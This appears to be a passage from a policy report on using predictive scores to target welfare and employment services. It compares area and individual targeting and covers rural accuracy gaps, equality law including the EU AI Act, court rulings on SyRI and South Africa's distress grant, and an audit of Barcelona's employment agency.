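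An agency can avoid scoring individuals altogether by serving everyone in the neediest areas. Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, compared the two approaches for outreach workers who go door to door to help tenants avoid eviction. Their measure, the Relative Efficiency of Non-Targeting (RENT), is

evictions reached by visiting whole neighbourhoods ÷ evictions reached by visiting high-risk properties,

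with the same budget for both. A value of 0.25 means that the whole-neighbourhood approach reaches a quarter as many.

They tested it on risk scores and court records for 26,770 properties in the city of St. Louis and the surrounding county. Although the area is highly segregated, high-risk properties were scattered widely enough that targeting individual properties worked much better than targeting whole neighbourhoods. In one simulation, a visit cut the chance of eviction by 30% and the budget was enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods. In the county, visits to individually targeted properties prevented an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visits to whole neighbourhoods.

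Individual targeting failed to win clearly in only one situation. The budget was small, moving between neighbourhoods cost 50 times as much as moving between properties, and workers had to visit properties strictly in order of risk. Rural outreach can look a lot like this. Suppose each place has n households, a share h of them at high risk, and getting there costs T times as much as one visit. If predictions are perfect and every place has the same h, then

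RENT = (T + hn)/(T + n).

For a neighbourhood of 100 households, 10 of them at high risk, RENT is 0.13 when T is 3. For a village of 20 households, two of them at high risk, it is 0.74 when T is 50. Once a team has driven to a remote village, visiting every household adds relatively little work. Individual targeting therefore has an advantage when high-risk households are scattered, but long distances remove much of it.

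Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, studied how privacy affects the same choice. When a payment goes only to poor households, neighbours can infer who is poor. The researchers required a form of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data barely changes what anyone else can learn. They proved that in large programmes this guarantee reduces efficiency by a negligible amount, whether the agency targets individuals or areas, so it hardly affects which approach is more efficient.

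Area targeting did better when budgets were small, data were expensive, few people were doing well, need was concentrated in certain areas, or individual need was hard to predict. In the version where an agency has no scores and must pay to learn each person's situation, individual targeting has the better worst-case guarantee only if the cost of a check, as a share of the cost of a place, is below

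α × q/(1 − q), where q = s(1 − G),

and also below 1 − α. Here s is the share of people who are not in need, and G is the Gini coefficient of that share across areas, which is zero when need is spread evenly. If 67% of people are not in need and capacity is 10%, a $100 place justifies a check of up to $17.50 when G is 0.05, but only up to $10 when G is 0.25. These figures describe large populations and worst cases, so they are a rough guide.

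When rural need is scattered, a low G suggests targeting individuals. But if the model can't distinguish between villagers, area targeting has an advantage, because errors about individuals largely cancel out in a village average. An agency could then use scores to choose villages and serve everyone in them. In countries where poverty is less clustered, this would send more money to people who don't need it.

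### What the planning models leave out

All these analyses add up benefits across the population. Jacobsen and Kohli acknowledge that, under their measure, a society where half the people have everything and half have nothing is equal to one where everybody has half. The Ethiopian study's formula favours the poorest, but it does not account for whether they live in villages or cities. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues leave fairness constraints to future work.

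*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) offers one way to add them. It measures each group's benefit by the expected number of people correctly selected, and adapts a rule called proportional fairness to account for group size. In its usual form, the rule maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the groups' benefits, so reaching 20 villagers instead of 10 counts as much as reaching 100 city residents instead of 50. Like the rule Osei tested, it would have to rely on predictions, so part of the true gap could remain.

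The models also leave out time. A planner who waits for better data may be too late for the people who most need help. *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments* (AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues, 2026) models people who show warning signs in each period and may then suffer the outcome the programme is meant to prevent. Suppose 100 people face a 50% risk per period and 900 face a 5% risk. After three periods, the agency can rank people much better, but only about 12 of the 100 have not yet suffered the outcome.

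Observing more people for the same length of time doesn't always reveal the best time to help them. In 29 of 30 simulated settings, AlHamidi and colleagues found pairs of populations that had identical records over two periods but different best dates for helping. After four periods, they found such pairs in only three settings, although the best date had often passed by then. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (2025) finds that larger budgets and greater inequality of risk both favour acting earlier. Remote villages usually take longest to survey, so the delay could harm them most.

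The Ethiopian comparison is between a $13 survey and a single $100 transfer. If the answers stay useful for four years, the survey costs $3.25 a year, which strengthens the case for collecting data.

### Reading the ratio group by group

A planner could repeat the same analysis for each group, though none of the studies above did this. The 2025 German study came closest, by suggesting that planners could simulate improvements for rural or underrepresented groups alone.

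The table shows by how many percentage points recall among the neediest tenth would change in the earlier example. In that example, need is identical in cities and villages, the model explains 64% of the variation in need in cities and 16% in villages, and a single cut-off selects 10% of people.

| One more percentage point of | Village recall | City recall | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | +1.94 | +2.54 | +2.24 |
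| R² in villages | +1.04 | −0.49 | +0.27 |
| R² in cities | −0.18 | +0.85 | +0.33 |

A point of capacity raises overall recall 8.3 times as much as a point of village R², but it raises village recall only 1.9 times as much, because better village scores also move places from cities to villages. Suppose a point of capacity costs $1 million and a point of village R² costs $250,000, so that capacity costs four times as much. Adding places then raises overall recall more per dollar, while improving village prediction raises village recall more per dollar. The table also shows that improving village prediction lowers city recall by half a point. A planner who looked only at overall recall and wanted to improve prediction would start with cities, although their predictions are already much better.

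To produce such a table, an agency can raise capacity in a simulation and recalculate recall for each group. To simulate better village predictions, it can use the German researchers' shortcut of moving each prediction a fixed share of the way towards the true value. Moving village predictions 6% of the way raises R² from 0.16 to 0.26. However, this barely widens the spread of village scores, whereas a truly better model would widen it, so the agency must recalibrate the scores before applying the common cut-off. Retraining the model with fewer village cases or inputs, as described earlier, is a more realistic test.

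The simulated changes have to be large enough to measure. If half of the 1,170 households in the Ethiopian test set were rural, the neediest tenth of those rural households would be about 59 households, and finding one more would raise recall by 1.7 points. A planner with a survey of that size should simulate changes of ten points or more and average the results over many random splits of the data.

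## Equality law, audits and the use of group data

Equality law bans discrimination on specific grounds, and in most countries living in the countryside is not one of them. An agency can therefore pass every fairness test the law requires without comparing its errors in villages and cities.

The United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics: race, sex, sexual orientation, age, disability, religion or belief, gender reassignment, pregnancy or maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. EU equality directives cover fewer characteristics. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination in federally funded programmes, covers race, colour and national origin.

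There are exceptions. In 2014 France added place of residence to its list of protected characteristics. It did so in a law on deprived urban neighbourhoods, mainly to help people whom employers rejected because of their address, but the wording also covers villagers. Northern Ireland's Rural Needs Act 2016 instead requires public authorities to consider rural needs when they design a policy or service. Some lists are open-ended. The European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status", and in *Carson v United Kingdom* (2010) the European Court of Human Rights accepted that this can include where a person lives. The applicants, British pensioners living abroad, still lost because the court did not consider their situation comparable to that of pensioners living in the UK.

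Rural residents also gain some protection if they mostly belong to a listed group. Suppose a programme finds 40% of poor households in villages and 70% in cities, and that 80% of an ethnic minority's poor households live in villages, compared with 20% of the majority's. The programme then finds 46% of the minority's poor households and 64% of the majority's, and an audit by ethnicity would reveal the gap. If the same share of each group's poor households lived in villages, the audit would find no gap.

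### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for public assistance, as Frota notes, and systems that help select people for jobs. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but never if it profiles individuals. The exemption may therefore cover a model that scores whole villages, but not one that scores individual residents.

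The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A fixed legal formula does not infer in this way. It is less clear whether the Act covers a simple proxy means test, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some basic statistical methods.

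*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The rules for benefit and employment systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make the systems they already used comply.

Three of the Act's rules bear on accuracy gaps.

- **Data quality.** Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The data must also take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate. A model trained mostly on city households and used nationwide could break this rule even though rural residence is not a protected ground. The Act does not say how representative is "sufficiently" representative.
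- **Sensitive data.** Under the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*, providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion and health. One condition in Article 4a is that other data, including synthetic data, would not do the job. An authority that builds a model and uses it under its own name counts as a provider.
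- **Fundamental rights assessment.** Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must describe who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do them, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The groups need not be protected ones, so a planner can name the residents of remote villages. But the body does not have to measure error rates for each group.

Address, sex and age are not in themselves special categories of data. An agency can therefore compare rural and urban errors under ordinary data protection rules, without the Article 4a permission.

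### Britain and the United States

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of Britain's Equality Act, obliges public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It governs how an authority decides and does not guarantee a result, but it can require an audit. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a police force had broken the duty by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not accept the supplier's secrecy about its training data as an excuse, and nobody had to prove that the software was biased. The Department for Work and Pensions could not test its advances model for bias by race, sex or disability, so it may have a legal problem as well as a statistical one.

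American federal policy has moved the other way. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing this doctrine, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed it from its Title VI regulations. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals cannot sue under such regulations, so people harmed by a skewed benefits model depended mostly on federal enforcement. Intentional discrimination remains unlawful. The ban on disparate impact in employment is in a statute, which only Congress can repeal, and some states, including Illinois, have their own bans.

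### Measuring, recalibrating and setting cut-offs

An agency that knows which group each person belongs to can use that information in three ways, and the legal risk grows as the information has more effect on decisions about individuals.

Measuring errors by group does not change anyone's score, so the main obstacle is data protection. Recalibrating by group does change scores, so two people with identical records can get different results because of their sex or ethnicity. The justification is that the new scores are more accurate, but courts disagree about whether that is enough. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that a sentencing tool may consider gender if this makes it more accurate. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices, even though the prices reflected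 real differences in risk.

Separate cut-offs are harder to defend because they can put someone with lower predicted need ahead of someone with higher predicted need. EU law allows some preferences for disadvantaged groups, but in *Marschall* (1997) the Court of Justice accepted a preference for women in promotions only because each male candidate still got an individual assessment. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 is stricter about employment tests, banning both adjusted scores and different cut-offs based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

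Because residence is usually not a protected ground, an agency can normally help rural residents by recalibrating village scores or reserving places for villages, if it has a reasonable justification. Even in France, where residence is protected, the labour code allows measures that favour residents of particular areas to promote equal treatment. However, if the people in nearly all of a region's villages belong to one ethnic group, a court may treat a rural cut-off as an ethnic one.

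### The SyRI judgment

Two courts have ruled against automated checks on welfare claimants without first deciding how accurate the checks were for each group. Frota describes how the Dutch system SyRI combined data from up to 17 government databases to produce fraud-risk scores for residents of low-income neighbourhoods. Residents received no notice and had no way to contest the result.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ended the use of SyRI by ruling that the law behind it violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system worked. The court noted that the system's use only in poor city districts could reinforce bias against them, but because of the secrecy it could not tell whether the system avoided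 this.

### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults with less than R624 a month. People had to apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, then checked them automatically against government databases and bank records. The regulations call this a "proxy means test", although the checks look up payments rather than estimate poverty from a household survey.

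In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court of South Africa declared several of the rules unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were out of date. The bank check counted any deposit as income, including loans and money held for someone else, and applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. The judge ruled that only regular income, or regular support that a person is legally entitled to, should count.

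The government defended the online-only rule by arguing that villagers without a smartphone could borrow one, if necessary from their chief. The judge answered that some eligible people in rural areas have no smartphone, cannot use a computer or have poor network coverage, and ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. The constitution does not list residence as a protected ground, and the judge did not need to add it because the ruling rested mainly on the right to social assistance and on whether the rules were reasonable.

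It also challenged the fixed capacity that planners usually take for granted. The government estimated that 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million, so it could have paid at most 57% of them even with perfect checks. The judge found that the government had used faulty checks to keep the number of recipients down, and struck down the rule that limited payments to the annual budget.

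The number of people the checks wrongly excluded is uncertain. The applicants cited a 2021 estimate of 35%, or about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, which researchers inferred from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), the applicants put the databases' error rate at 33% at the appeal and said 99% of individual appeals failed.

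The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the government admitted outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and correct the record. It argued that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", and that the wider grant could cost up to R139 billion a year. Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November. About 8 million people were receiving the grant.

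The legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that automated decisions are not unlawful in themselves, but that agencies must monitor them against constitutional standards.

### Auditing a whole process in Barcelona

Neither court had a full audit of the system it was judging. *Applied and Filtered*, by Galdón-Clavell (2026) of the auditing firm Eticas, gives an idea of what one could cover. It audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Agency staff search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send employers a shortlist. The audit follows this process through seven stages and notes what the agency could not see at each one.

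| Stage | What the agency could not see or check |
|---|---|
| Employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements were discriminatory, since nobody reviewed them |
| One analyst takes the case | How that analyst's decisions compared with others' |
| Analyst chooses search terms | Which terms analysts used |
| Platform searches | How it matches and ranks people, and whether analysts filtered by sex or age |
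| Platform returns profiles | Who was left out |
| Analyst writes the shortlist | Why analysts included or rejected each person |
| Employer decides | What happened to the shortlisted candidates |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Larger gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell compared shortlisting rates for particular kinds of job, so an audit of overall results alone would have missed them. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign, but EU law sets no such threshold.

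| Group of candidates or jobs | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Pay of €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Pay above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or somebody may have removed them from the file. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.5%, but this is based on only ten shortlisted entries out of 285.

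The figures on origin are less reliable. Spanish candidates were shortlisted more often than foreigners, at 10.3% compared with about 6%. But according to the audit, 0.077% of the 242 people in the non-EU group reached employers, which is impossible, since even one person would be 0.4%.

The audit cannot show whether the platform, the analysts or the mix of candidates caused the gaps, because its data did not include qualifications or work experience. The data also left out candidates' place of residence, which an employment service covering both towns and villages would need to add before using the same method.

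New York City's Local Law 144 requires a much narrower check, a yearly bias audit of the automated hiring tool alone. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers, which found that only 5% had published an audit and that nearly all of those audits reported ratios above the 0.8 benchmark.

An audit's results also depend on its date. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so women's relative position probably improved. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should track such figures continuously between formal audits, a service that firms like Eticas could provide.
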